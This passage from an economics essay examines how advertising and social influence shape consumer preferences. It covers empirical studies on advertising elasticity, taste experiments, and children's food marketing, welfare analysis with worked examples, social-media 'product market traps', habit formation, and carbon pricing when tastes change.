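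Stopping altogether would be different, because the first advertisements raise sales more than later ones do. In the researchers' model, sales are proportional to $(1+A)^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is roughly the elasticity and $A$ is a running total of past advertising that gives less weight to older weeks. For a brand that advertises as much as the median brand, $A$ is about 350. Since $351^{0.014}=1.086$, the brand would eventually lose about 8 per cent of its sales if it stopped. In the example, it would lose $24,000 a week in profit on those sales and save $28,000 on advertising, so it would come close to breaking even. About a third of all the brands earned a positive return on their advertising as a whole, though for most brands the estimate was too uncertain to tell a gain from a loss.

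To explain why firms would waste so much money, Shapiro and colleagues suggest that marketing managers don't want to discover that their campaigns fail, and that firms may rely on analyses that confuse the effect of advertising with its timing. Earlier published studies found average elasticities above 0.15, perhaps because large effects are easier to publish. But randomised experiments on American cable viewers in the 1980s found an average of only 0.05 for established products. Shapiro and colleagues also studied only well-known brands. Advertising might raise sales of a new product much more, as the informative view implies.

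### New spending or a change of brand?

When advertising does increase a brand's sales, the extra customers may come from rival brands. Marshall called this *combative* advertising, in contrast to *constructive* advertising, which gives people useful information. Shapiro and colleagues also estimated how each brand's sales responded to advertising by its leading competitor. The typical effect was close to zero. About 10 per cent of brands clearly lost sales when the competitor advertised, and another 10 per cent clearly gained, perhaps because the advertising reminded people of that kind of product.

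Bronnenberg, Dubé and Mela (2009) studied how people shopped when they could easily skip advertisements. A large sample of American households was offered a free digital video recorder, and nearly one in five accepted. The researchers then tracked the households' purchases in 48 categories of packaged goods for about two years. They found that the recorders had no effect on how much households spent on advertised brands. One possible reason is that people with recorders skipped surprisingly few advertisements. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would shop if they saw no advertising.

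Advertising can raise total spending only if people save less, borrow more or work longer. Otherwise, whatever they spend on a yellow raincoat they can't spend on something else. In 1980 the economists Richard Ashley, Clive Granger and Schmalensee compared total advertising with total consumption in the United States. They found no clear evidence that past advertising helped to predict consumption, but some evidence that past consumption helped to predict advertising. This would make sense if firms set their advertising budgets as a share of sales.

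Stuart Fraser and David Paton reported in 2003 that more advertising was associated with longer working hours in Britain, as Galbraith would have expected. But wages, taxes and the kinds of jobs people did were changing at the same time, and the effects of these changes are hard to separate from that of advertising in national figures. It remains unclear whether advertising makes people spend or work more overall.

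### Does the label change the taste?

Some researchers have given people identical drinks with different labels to test whether marketing makes them enjoy a product more, which sales figures can't show. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), volunteers in a brain scanner tasted wines they believed to be different. When the experimenters told them that a wine was more expensive, they said it tasted better, and a part of the brain associated with pleasure was more active.

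In *How context alters value*, Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in 30 people. The tasters gave the same wines an average rating of 5.21 when they were priced at €18 and 4.19 when they were priced at €3. When they tasted the wines a week later without a price, the average was 5.03. So the low price made the wine noticeably less pleasant, while the high price hardly improved it.

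An experiment in a more natural setting gave the opposite result. In *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021) offered wine to 140 visitors at a public event in Basel. Visitors liked a 10-franc wine better when told it cost 40 francs, but they liked a 65-franc wine just as much when told it cost 16. When they knew the true prices, they liked the cheap and expensive wines about equally. If high prices generally made wine taste better, they should have liked the expensive wine more. Price probably does affect enjoyment, but the effect seems to depend on the circumstances.

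Brand names can have a similar effect. *Does Taste Matter?* describes an experiment in which people drank the same cola mixture under four names. They found it more pleasant when it was called Coca-Cola or Pepsi than when it was called River Cola or T-Cola, a brand the experimenters had invented. But people know Coca-Cola from drinking it as well as from advertisements, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference is due to advertising.

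On the complementary view, a famous name or a high price adds to the pleasure of the drink. Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers behind the 2008 wine experiment, gave an explanation closer to the informative view. He told Caltech that expensive wines usually are better, so it makes sense for the brain to consider price when judging taste. The persuasive view would have more support if people kept liking a wine better after the misleading price was removed, but none of these experiments tested that.

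### Children and food

Children know less about products than adults do, and may not realise that an advertiser wants to sell them something. They have also had less time to form tastes of their own. If advertising can create wants, the effect should be easiest to see in children.

In a well-known experiment described by NEJM Clinician, 63 children aged 3 to 5 from low-income families tasted five pairs of identical foods and drinks, one of each pair in McDonald's packaging and the other in plain packaging of a similar shape. The children tended to say that the McDonald's version tasted better, but its packaging was also more colourful. Elliott (2014) re-examined the question in her own experiment and suggested that with preschool children the wrapping may matter more than the brand. In *Food packaging cues influence taste perception*, Enax, Weber and colleagues (2015) found that packaging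 could also make a healthy snack more appealing. They gave 179 schoolchildren three identical snacks of yogurt, cereal and fruit in different packages. The package affected how the snack tasted to the children and how hard they would work to get it.

Larger reviews find that food marketing does affect children, at least briefly. *Association of Food and Nonalcoholic Beverage Marketing With Children and Adolescents’ Eating* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 96 studies, two thirds of them randomised trials. Children who saw more food marketing ate more, preferred and chose the marketed foods more often, and asked their parents for them more. The review found no clear evidence that families bought more of these foods, perhaps because parents often refuse.

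Individual trial results are less consistent than this summary suggests. In the 2025 review *Food marketing, eating and health outcomes in children and adults*, only five of 12 randomised trials of television advertising with children found a significant effect. Eight trials, including one of those five, found no significant effect on at least one of the outcomes they measured.

Most of these experiments measure what a child chooses or eats shortly after seeing an advertisement. A child who asks for a burger after watching a burger commercial may only have been reminded of burgers, without liking them any more than before. There is less evidence of longer-lasting effects. *Would Reducing Children's Exposure to Food Advertising Prevent Unhealthy Weight Gain?* cites a study of children aged 8 to 12 in which those who reported seeing more marketing by social media influencers consumed more unhealthy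 drinks two years later. Their tastes may have changed, but children who already like such drinks may also be more likely to follow influencers who promote them.

### Decades of marketing

Marketing could still have had a large influence on what people want, despite the small effects that Shapiro and colleagues found, because their method deliberately leaves out permanent differences between stores. If forty years of advertising had doubled a city's taste for cola, its stores would sell twice as much cola in every week of the data, and the researchers would treat this as a fixed feature of the city rather than an effect of advertising. They would also treat a gradual nationwide change as a national trend.

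The researchers also did not observe anything close to a world without advertising. After they adjusted for season, store and national changes, a typical brand's running total of past advertising varied by only about 3 per cent of its average. Variation of this size can show whether a small increase in advertising raises sales slightly. To predict what would happen with no advertising, the researchers had to assume that the same formula applied far outside the range of their data.

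The model also assumes that advertising wears off. Its effect shrinks by 10 per cent each week, so about a third remains after ten weeks and almost none after a year. This assumption suits a campaign that reminds people to buy soup, but not a preference that begins with an advertisement and that each purchase then renews. The lasting brand preferences of Americans who moved between states may have formed in this second way.

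If advertising changed preferences slowly enough, the effect would not be visible from week to week. Suppose all soft drink advertising together raises the share of people who think it normal to have a soft drink with dinner by half a percentage point a year. The share would rise by 20 points over 40 years, but by only about a hundredth of a point a week, which is far too little to detect in sales. No single brand would have caused much of the change, and a firm that stopped advertising might lose very few customers because other firms would keep advertising.

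This example shows only that such an effect could exist. Over the same 40 years, incomes, refrigerators and supermarkets would also have changed what people drink. Better evidence might come from places that restrict advertising for a long time. *Environmental Determinants of Pediatric Obesity*, a 2026 review, reports that children in Quebec and the United Kingdom saw less marketing of unhealthy food after restrictions, and that diets showed favourable trends. But governments often restrict advertising when people are already worried about what children eat, and worried parents may change the family's meals even without restrictions.

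## Whether advertising that shifts demand makes people better off

Suppose an advertisement makes people willing to pay more for a product. Consumer surplus depends on what buyers are willing to pay, so an economist has to decide whether to measure it using their valuations from before or after the advertisement. This choice can determine whether the advertisement counts as a gain or a loss, even when economists agree on every price, sale and profit.

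### A monopolist and a hundred buyers

In a simple example, a firm is the only seller of a product that it makes at no cost. It has 100 possible buyers, who each want one unit. The most they would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so at a price $p$ the firm sells $100(1-p)$ units. It earns the most at a price of 0.50, where it sells 50 units and brings in 25. The 50 buyers value the product at 0.75 on average, so their surplus is $50\times(0.75-0.50)=12.5$.

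The firm then spends 4 on a campaign that multiplies every valuation by 1.2. Its best price rises to 0.60, and the same 50 people buy. The firm takes in 30, and after paying for the campaign it is better off by 1. An economist can calculate what has happened to the buyers in three ways:

| Tastes used to value the product | Buyers' surplus before | Buyers' surplus after | Firm's gain | Change in total welfare |
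|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes throughout | 12.5 | 7.5 | 1 | −4 |
| New tastes throughout | 20 | 15 | 1 | −4 |
| Tastes at the time | 12.5 | 15 | 1 | +3.5 |

Judged by the old tastes, buyers pay 0.60 for a product worth 0.75 to them on average, and ten of them pay more than it is worth to them. Judged by the new tastes, the product is worth 0.90 on average, but they used to pay only 0.50 for it. In both cases the same people end up with the same product, so the higher price only moves 5 from them to the firm, and the 4 spent on the campaign is wasted. In the third calculation, the campaign makes the product worth 0.15 more to the average buyer, for a total gain of 7.5, which is more than the campaign cost.

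### Why a monopolist might advertise too much

The economist Dorothea Braithwaite used the old tastes in 1928 to argue that advertising harms consumers unless it lowers the price. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, allowed either the old or the new tastes as the standard, as long as it stayed the same before and after, and they counted the firm's profit as part of welfare. For a small increase in advertising, they found that

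$$\Delta W\approx\Delta\Pi-Q\,\Delta p,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in welfare, $\Delta\Pi$ the change in profit, $Q$ the number of units sold at first and $\Delta p$ the rise in price. In the example this gives $1-50\times0.10=-4$, which is exact because sales don't change.

A profit-maximising firm advertises until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point $\Delta\Pi$ is zero, but $\Delta W$ is negative if the extra advertising still raises the price. Cutting back slightly would cost the firm almost nothing and save its customers money. Dixit and Norman concluded that a monopolist whose advertising raises its price advertises too much by either standard.

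Some advertising of this kind can still raise welfare, because a monopolist sells too few units without it. Suppose each unit costs 0.20 to make, and the campaign raises the price from 0.60 to 0.70 and sales from 40 to about 41.7. The extra units are worth 0.65 more than they cost to make if judged by consumers' old tastes, and 0.85 more if judged by their new ones. But the firm's profit before advertising costs rises by 4.83. A campaign that cost 0.50 would therefore raise welfare, while one that cost 4 would lower it and still be profitable. For Dixit and Norman, profitability is necessary but not sufficient for a small amount of such advertising to be desirable.

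The result depends heavily on advertising raising the price. If advertising lowers a monopolist's price, the last term in the formula adds to welfare, and the monopolist advertises too little even by a fixed standard. Bagwell describes the evidence that advertising raises prices as mixed, at least in markets with several firms. But Dixit and Norman found that these markets could have too much advertising even if prices fell, because each firm ignores the profits its rivals lose when it takes their customers.

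Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, gives an example in which advertising leaves people worse off whether they are judged by their old tastes or their new ones. Suppose apple growers and pear growers each have 100 of their own fruit, and the apple growers trade 40 apples for 50 pears. The apple growers' association then uses up 5 apples on a campaign that makes pear growers keener on apples, and the trade becomes 34 apples for 55 pears. The pear growers end up with 34 apples and 45 pears instead of 40 and 50, so they are worse off by any fixed tastes for which more fruit is better. One could say they had gained only by claiming that the campaign made each apple more enjoyable.

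### New buyers and prestige

In *Advertising and Welfare*, Carl Shapiro (1980) objected that Dixit and Norman had overlooked a gain that can arise when there is more than one consumer. For example, a seller has one concert ticket, for which Ann would pay 6 and Ben would pay 2, so Ann buys it for 6. If an advertising campaign costing 2 raises Ben's valuation to 9, he buys the ticket for 9 instead. By the new tastes, Ben values the ticket at 3 more than Ann does, so moving it to him produces a gain of 3 for a cost of 2. Dixit and Norman's formula would give a loss of 2, because it assumes that goods were already going to the people who value them most by the new tastes.

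This objection holds only if advertising changes who buys and we judge the result by the new tastes. Judged by the old tastes, the ticket has gone to someone who hardly wanted it. The objection also doesn't apply to the monopoly example, where the campaign keeps the buyers in the same order and the same 50 people buy.

Advertising may also raise demand by telling people that a product exists. Suppose that only half of the 100 buyers have heard of the monopolist's product, and that both halves have the same distribution of valuations. A campaign that reaches the other half leaves the price at 0.50 and doubles sales from 25 to 50. Before the cost of the campaign, profit rises by 12.5 and consumer surplus by 6.25. Nobody's tastes have changed, so we can add up these gains without choosing between tastes before and after the campaign. The firm would reject a campaign that cost 15, although the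 total gain would be 18.75, so it advertises too little.

According to Bagwell, Fisher and McGowan (1979) stressed in *Advertising and Welfare* that buyers may value the prestige that advertising gives a product. A yellow raincoat may be worth more to its wearer after a campaign that makes her look adventurous in it. If it is, the third calculation is the right one, even though the price has gone up. But her willingness to pay more does not show that she gets more out of the coat, so Fisher and McGowan's objection depends on what the advertisement did for her.

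### When a monopolist might advertise too little

Becker and Murphy also compare situations using buyers' valuations in each one. Tastes stay fixed in their model, so they don't have to choose between old and new tastes. This comparison can reverse the conclusion about the amount of advertising.

Let the monopolist choose the size of its campaign, and suppose that raising every valuation by a fraction $a$ costs $100a^2$. A rise of 20 per cent then costs 4, as before. The firm's revenue is $25(1+a)$ and the buyers' surplus is $12.5(1+a)$, so the firm and society as a whole want to maximise different things:

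$$\underbrace{25(1+a)-100a^2}_{\text{firm: best at }a=0.125}\qquad\underbrace{37.5(1+a)-100a^2}_{\text{firm and buyers: best at }a=0.1875}$$

The firm's advertising raises valuations by 12.5 per cent, but an increase of 18.75 per cent would be best for the firm and its buyers together. By either of Dixit and Norman's standards, however, it would be best not to advertise.

The firm advertises too little because it can't collect all the value its advertising adds for buyers. When the campaign raises valuations by 20 per cent, the least keen buyer gains 0.10, so the firm can raise its price by only that much without losing her. The average buyer gains 0.15 and the keenest gains 0.20. A firm that could aim different advertisements and prices at different people would keep more of these gains, and Bagwell notes that it would then be more likely to advertise the right amount.

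Advertising that raises valuations most among the least keen buyers can have the opposite result. Suppose one buyer would pay 10 and another 6, so the firm charges 6 and sells to both. A campaign costing 4 raises the second buyer's valuation to 9 and leaves the first's at 10. The firm now charges 9, and its profit rises by 2 after paying for the campaign, while the buyers' surplus falls from 4 to 1. Total welfare therefore falls by 1, if surplus before and after the campaign is measured by the valuations buyers hold at each time.

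A monopolist advertises too little if people benefit from the advertising and it doesn't raise the price. If advertising does raise the price, this conclusion needs further assumptions. Bagwell shows that it is enough to assume that the keenest buyers gain the most from extra advertising and that the firm doesn't sell less as a result of it.

### Advertisements as a bad

Advertising can be what economists call a *bad*, something people would pay to avoid or must be paid to accept. Suppose a viewer values a television programme at $5 and would pay $3 to avoid sitting through its advertisements. She still watches, because she comes out ahead by $2. The programme is in effect her payment for accepting the advertisements.

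Becker and Murphy argue that there can be too little advertising even when it is something viewers would rather avoid, provided that they accept it voluntarily and the price of the advertised product doesn't rise. This seems right if viewers know how the advertising will affect them. But a viewer who expects only three minutes of boredom may end up worse off if an ad also leaves her worrying for a month about how her elbows look.

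Voluntary viewing doesn't guarantee the right amount of advertising either. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (1999) gives a model in which broadcasters may carry too much or too little, depending on how much the advertisements annoy viewers, how easily one programme can replace another, and how much advertisers expect to gain from reaching viewers.

The economist John Quiggin argues that billboard advertisers take people's attention without paying for it, and proposes taxing them at rates comparable to what television stations charge for advertising. One reader of Quiggin's blog replied that outdoor advertising pays for bus shelters and helps fund public transport. These benefits are a kind of compensation, but they don't reach everyone who has to look at the billboards.

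Quiggin also thinks that Becker and Murphy's model mostly supports Galbraith, because an advertisement can sell a product by making people discontented with what they already have. Becker and Murphy had accepted that advertisements can do this, and compared such advertisements to a death or a divorce, which makes people unhappy and may make them drink more. So advertising can raise what people will pay for a product by making them better off with it or, as with the elbow cream, worse off without it.

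The two kinds of advertising can produce the same sales. Suppose the monopolist's original campaign instead makes everyone who goes without the product worse off by a fifth of their old valuation, and adds nothing to the pleasure of having it. Someone whose old valuation was 0.50 will still pay up to 0.60, because she now pays partly to avoid a loss of 0.10. The price, sales and profit are the same as in the original example.

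Compared with life before the campaign, however, the 50 buyers have a surplus of only 7.5, and the 50 people who don't buy have lost 2.5 between them. The consumers' total therefore falls from 12.5 to 5. The firm gains 1, so welfare falls by 6.5. An economist who looked only at purchases and used the valuations at the time would report a rise of 3.5.

### Advertising and life satisfaction in Europe

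Since researchers can't separate these cases by looking at purchases, some have asked people how satisfied they are. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) combines national advertising spending with survey answers from about 900,000 people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011. People rated their satisfaction with their lives on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.98.

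Countries differ in many lasting ways, so the researchers compared each country with itself over time and removed changes that all the countries shared. They also adjusted for income per person, unemployment and personal characteristics such as age, education and marriage. Satisfaction tended to fall in the years after advertising rose. The estimates imply that when a country doubles its advertising, average satisfaction later falls by about 0.07 points, or 2.3 per cent. Michel and colleagues report 3 per cent, but they use an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. A fall of 0.07 points is about two fifths of the difference in satisfaction they found between married and unmarried people.

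Michel and colleagues also found no sign that satisfaction in earlier years predicted advertising. When they controlled for advertising, the estimated benefit of higher national income roughly doubled. If advertising does make people less satisfied, it may cancel part of the benefit of economic growth, which would help explain the Easterlin paradox.

But the researchers don't claim to have shown that advertising was the cause, and some of their other results should make us cautious. The link came from newspaper and magazine advertising. The estimate for television was positive, though not statistically significant, and those for radio and cinema were close to zero. Yet television seems at least as likely as newspapers to make people envious. When the researchers split the period in two and left out the former communist countries, every estimate was still negative but none was statistically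 significant.

Some of the spending figures also look doubtful, such as 2.1 per cent of national income in Croatia and 0.006 per cent in neighbouring Slovenia. The study compares each country only with itself, so errors in these figures could affect the result only if they changed over time. The study gives some reason to worry about advertising, but I would not put much weight on the exact size of the effect it estimates.

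### Products that their users wish did not exist

Choices can mislead economists about welfare even when nobody's tastes have changed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied TikTok and Instagram, which people may use mainly because everyone around them does. Let $u(1,X)$ be a person's utility from using a platform when a share $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ the same person's utility from staying off it. For a free product,

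$$\text{consumer surplus}=u(1,X)-u(0,X),$$

$$\text{gain from the product's existence}=u(1,X)-u(0,0).$$

A user's consumer surplus equals her gain from the platform's existence if other people's use wouldn't affect her when she stayed off it. If staying off would make her feel left out, her consumer surplus is larger than that gain. When the surplus is positive and the gain is negative, she is in what Bursztyn and colleagues call a *product market trap*, where she uses the product but would be better off if nobody had it.

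The researchers ran their experiment in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would have to be paid to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. A computer set the offer at random, and students could receive it only if they had said they would accept less, so they had no reason to exaggerate. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. When the researchers told them that the other participating students at their university would also be asked to leave, the averages fell to $39 and $37.

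Finally, the researchers asked about closing all the participating students' accounts at once, including the person's own. The average TikTok user would pay $24 for this and the average Instagram user $6, with 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users willing to pay something. The answers imply that, compared with a campus without TikTok, the average TikTok user is $24 worse off now and would be $79 worse off as the only one to leave.

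A student with a stable ranking can give all these answers. She most prefers a campus without TikTok, then being on TikTok with everyone else, and last being the only one off it. She needn't lack self-control or misunderstand her habits, unlike the people who paid to limit their phone use.

The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, in case students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the idea of switching everyone's phones off. Users placed a large positive value on having the map apps available. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 83 per cent of students who didn't use TikTok would also pay to have it switched off on campus. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out, which 40 per cent gave for TikTok and 76 per cent for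 Instagram.

The exact shares of trapped users are less certain. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. About 72 per cent of the users in the final sample were women. Some students may also have wanted a four-week break on their campus without wanting a world without the product. When asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, compared with the 60 per cent who would pay for the break. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent preferred a world without it, more than the share who would pay for the break.

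Some students doubted that the mass switch-off would happen, and put its chances at about 45 per cent on average for Instagram. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so disbelief probably didn't cause the result.

Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a firm can profit by making life worse for people who don't have its product. For example, iPhones show messages from other iPhones in blue and messages from Android phones in green. This may sell iPhones to teenagers who dread being the only one in a group whose messages are green, without making the phone any better. An advertisement that persuades them all their friends already have an iPhone could work the same way.

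## What happens to predictions when tastes respond to the economy

What a phone is worth to a teenager depends partly on how many friends already have one, and what a cigarette is worth to a smoker depends partly on how much he smoked last year. When past purchases affect present wants in this way, a price change goes on affecting demand long after the price has settled. The simplest equation for this is

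$$q_t=a-c\,p_t+b\,q_{t-1},$$

where $q_t$ is the amount people buy in year $t$ and $p_t$ is the price. The number $c$ measures their direct response to the price, and $b$, which is between 0 and 1, measures how strongly last year's purchases affect this year's.

Suppose $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.6, and the price rises permanently by 1. Purchases fall by 1 in the first year. In the second year they are 1 lower because of the price and another 0.6 lower because people bought less the year before. The total fall grows from 1 to 1.6, then 1.96, and approaches

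$$1+0.6+0.6^2+\dots=\frac{c}{1-b}=2.5.$$

An analyst who assumes fixed tastes and relies on the first year's figure will predict only 40 per cent of the eventual effect. If a government wants to cut purchases by 5, this analyst will recommend a tax of 5, which would eventually cut them by 12.5. A tax of 2 would be enough, although it would cut purchases by only 2 in the first year. Even a tax of 1 that lasted one year would leave purchases 0.6 lower the next year and 0.36 lower the year after that.

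Economists disagree widely about how strong such effects are. Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates of the strength of habits from 81 studies. The average was 0.4, but studies of whole economies averaged 0.6 and studies of individual people or households 0.1. These estimates don't measure exactly the same thing as $b$ in a demand equation for one good, but they show how uncertain a forecast can be. The long-run effect of a price change is 11 per cent larger than the first-year effect if $b$ is 0.1, and 150 per cent larger if $b$ is 0.6.

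### Skill, habit or taste?

Suppose a city rents out bicycles cheaply for one summer, and people still cycle more the next year, after the price has gone back up. They may have become better at riding in traffic, a skill Stigler and Becker would call consumption capital. They may cycle out of habit, or they may have come to enjoy it. All three explanations lead to the same equation.

Past cycling may also have no effect. Someone who lives near work will cycle a lot every year, so her cycling this year will resemble last year's even though one doesn't cause the other. Past prices help to rule this out. If past purchases matter, a price that was 1 higher last year should reduce this year's purchases by $bc$, or 0.6 in the example, whereas it should make no difference if people merely have lasting reasons to cycle. Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment provided similar evidence that past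 use matters, because participants still used their apps less after the payments had ended.

Economists can't use people's responses to announced future prices to distinguish skill, habit and taste, because someone who expects to lose any of them has the same reason to cut back early.

Studies of people who move provide evidence about travel as well as brands and food. *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous* (Mattauch and Hepburn, 2016) describes research by Weinberger and Goetzke, who found that people who moved from a city with good public transport to one where most people drive tended to own fewer cars. Experiences in youth can also affect how people travel later, even if they don't move. Severen and Van Benthem found that Americans who reached driving age during the 1979 oil crisis were less likely to drive to work in 2000. Neither finding shows whether these people liked driving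 less or had less practice at it.

Better evidence of taste would come from people who have seen others use a product but have never used it themselves. If a woman grew up among cyclists but never rode a bicycle, skill and habit can't explain why she wants one. But she might want one only because she knows more about cycling than someone from a town without cyclists. A researcher could test this by giving both people the same information and seeing whether one still wanted a bicycle more than the other.

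Some changes of taste don't depend on new information. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) treats each option as a set of features, only some of which matter to a person at a given time. For example, a driver may have known for years how much her car pollutes but start to care only after she has a child. Her ranking of cars then changes without any change in her beliefs about them.

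### People who see the change coming

A forecast also depends on whether people foresee how their wants will change. Suppose that each unit someone consumed last year makes a unit worth 0.4 more to her this year. If she ignores the future, she buys

$$q_t=a-p_t+0.4\,q_{t-1}.$$

If she looks ahead and cares equally about every year, she also counts what this year's purchases will add to the value of next year's:

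$$q_t=a-p_t+0.4\,q_{t-1}+0.4\,q_{t+1}.$$

When the price rises by 1, these two people respond very differently:

| Price rise | When purchases change | Ignores the future | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one year only | That year | −1 | −1.25 |
| Permanent, without warning | First year | −1 | −2.5 |
| Permanent, without warning | In the long run | −1.67 | −5 |
| Permanent, announced a year early | Year before the rise | 0 | −1.25 |

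In the first year, the person who looks ahead responds twice as strongly to a permanent price rise as to a temporary one. An analyst who studied only brief price changes would therefore underestimate her response to a lasting tax, even in its first year. The person who ignores the future responds equally to both at first, and participants in the phone experiment mostly behaved like this second person.

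### Same resources, different tastes

In the habit equation, how much people buy at first makes no difference in the long run. Two towns with the same price and the same $a$, $b$ and $c$ end up buying the same amount, even if one starts out buying ten times as much as the other. But under *path dependence*, the starting point or some later event determines where a society ends up.

Borissov and Hashimzade (2025), in *Green Transition with Dynamic Social Preferences*, show how this can happen when people influence one another's tastes. In their model each household buys either a green good or a brown one, such as an electric or a petrol car. It has its own lasting preference for the green good, $\gamma$, which it multiplies by a social influence, $\lambda$, that grows as more people buy green. The household buys the green good if

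$$\lambda\gamma>\frac{p}{1+\tau},$$

where $p$ is the price of the green good relative to the brown one before tax, and $\tau$ is the rate of tax on the brown good.

Suppose the two goods cost the same, $\gamma$ is spread evenly between 0.75 and 1.25, and $\lambda$ is one half plus the share of households that bought green last year. In a country where 60 per cent of households buy green, the share rises to 68 per cent the next year, then 81, 97 and finally 100. In a country that starts at 40 per cent, the share falls to 28 and then to zero. The two countries end up at opposite extremes even though they have the same technology and the same mix of individual preferences.

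To make everyone in the second country buy green at once, the government would need a tax of 48 per cent. But a tax of 10 per cent would raise the share who buy green from 40 to 48 per cent in the first year and to 64 in the second. The government could then abolish the tax, and the share would still rise to 75, 90 and 100 per cent. Borissov and Hashimzade's main point about policy is that a government that takes social influence into account can use a lower tax, and may later be able to remove it.

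Relying on this would be risky. If the country in the example had started at 30 per cent, the same 10 per cent tax would have failed and the share would have fallen to zero, and a government is unlikely to know exactly where the threshold is. The tax can be removed only if even the household that likes the green good least would choose it without a tax once everyone else had. That is easy to assume in a model where the two goods do the same job, but much harder to believe of farmers who need to tow a trailer.

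Clear cases of path dependence in tastes are also hard to find. Europe has taxed motor fuel much more heavily than the United States for decades, and American cities depend more on cars. Americans may have come to like driving more as a result, but they also live farther from shops and workplaces, which would lead people with European tastes to drive more too.

### A carbon price that changes tastes

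These questions matter for climate policy. A *carbon price* makes people pay for the greenhouse gases they emit, usually through a tax. Economists often recommend setting it equal to the harm one more tonne of emissions would do, or just high enough to meet a national target for emissions. In both calculations, they usually take people's tastes as given.

Mattauch and Hepburn argue that this is unsafe over the decades that climate policy has to cover. They expect a population's tastes to change slowly, mostly because people learn from one another, but think even slow changes matter over such long periods. Cities shape how people like to travel, for example, and nutrition lessons can shape what children like to eat. Status symbols change too. In Veblen's time the rich showed off their leisure, whereas many people now work longer hours to buy things to show off.

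Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, put the argument into a model. A consumer chooses between a clean good and a dirty one. Her "appreciation" of the clean good is a number $A$ between 0 and 1, and a higher number means that she puts more weight on the clean good. If both goods cost 1 before tax, then in the version of the model that they illustrate with numbers she buys them in the ratio

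$$\frac{C}{D}=\frac{A}{1-A}\,(1+\tau)^2,\qquad A=0.3+\beta\tau,$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the amounts of the clean and dirty goods, and $\tau$ is the tax on each unit of the dirty one. If $\beta$ is positive, the tax makes her appreciate the clean good more, which economists call *crowding in*. If $\beta$ is negative, the tax weakens her own motivation to buy clean goods, which they call *crowding out*.

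Without a tax, she buys 3 units of the clean good for every 7 of the dirty one. Suppose the government wants her to buy equal amounts. If the tax has no effect on her tastes, it has to be 0.53. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a tax of 0.39 is enough, because the tax also shifts her tastes toward the clean good. If $\beta$ is −0.1, the tax has to be 1.00, because it shifts her tastes the other way. In this last case, no tax can get her to buy more than about 1.1 times as much of the clean good as of the dirty one, because a very high tax puts her off the clean good more than it encourages her to buy it.

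An information campaign could also reduce the tax needed. If it raised her appreciation from 0.3 to 0.4 and the tax had no effect on her tastes, a tax of 0.22 would meet the target. Mattauch and colleagues apply the same reasoning to streets and railways. When today's taxpayers pay for a tram line, the next generation finds trams more convenient and also likes them more, having grown up with them, so a planner who counts only the convenience will build too few lines.

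Consumers may also influence one another, as in Borissov and Hashimzade's model. In *The social multiplier of environmental policy*, Konc, Savin and van den Bergh (2021) simulated people whose social networks shape their tastes. Under what they regard as realistic assumptions, social influence multiplied the effect of a carbon tax by 1.30 and allowed a tax 38 per cent lower to achieve the same effect. With straight-line demand, a multiplier of 1.30 would allow a tax only 23 per cent lower, so the size of the reduction seems to depend on the shape of demand in their model. They found that the multiplier depends on how strongly people influence one another, who knows whom, and how tastes and incomes differ at the start.

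### Does a carbon tax make people greener?

All these results depend on how a tax affects tastes, and the evidence is mixed even on the direction of the effect. Lanz, Wurlod and colleagues (2014), in *The behavioral effect of Pigovian regulation*, used an experiment with real products to test whether a carbon price weakens people's own motivation to choose cleaner products. When shoppers learned the carbon emissions of different products, some switched to cleaner ones without any tax. Mattauch and colleagues report that a carbon price of £19 a tonne weakened this motivation so much that offsetting the loss would take a further rise of up to £48.

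*Carbon Taxes Crowd Out Climate Concern* (Pizzo, Gravert and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect among 3,006 people in the United Kingdom. Participants earned £20 and chose between pairs of products such as dairy and plant-based ice cream. Thirty of them received the products they chose, so the choices could have real consequences. Some participants saw a carbon tax on the high-carbon product, and others saw an import tax of the same size. When the tax was zero, the carbon group chose the high-carbon product 76 per cent of the time and the import group chose it 82 per cent of the time. With a tax of 20 per cent, the shares were 64 and 61 per cent. After adjusting for choices made without a tax, the experimenters found that the carbon group would pay 4.4 per cent more for the high-carbon product than the import group would. People who worried most about the climate accounted for the difference.

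Pizzo and colleagues suggest that these people felt free to buy the high-carbon product once they had paid for the damage. This may have been reasonable, because the experimenters had told them that the carbon tax would pay for emission permits that nobody could then use, so buying the taxed product helped to reduce emissions elsewhere. The participants could have made these choices without any change in how much they cared about the climate.

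An experiment on fuel gave a more favourable result. Eßer (2026), in *Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing*, asked about 2,600 people in Germany to choose between a car trip and a train trip at different fuel prices. On average, showing people how much of the fuel price was a carbon price made them less willing to pay for fuel. It had the opposite effect in some groups, apparently because they misunderstood the policy. Explaining how carbon pricing works reduced the problem. This suggests that $\beta$ depends partly on what a government tells consumers.

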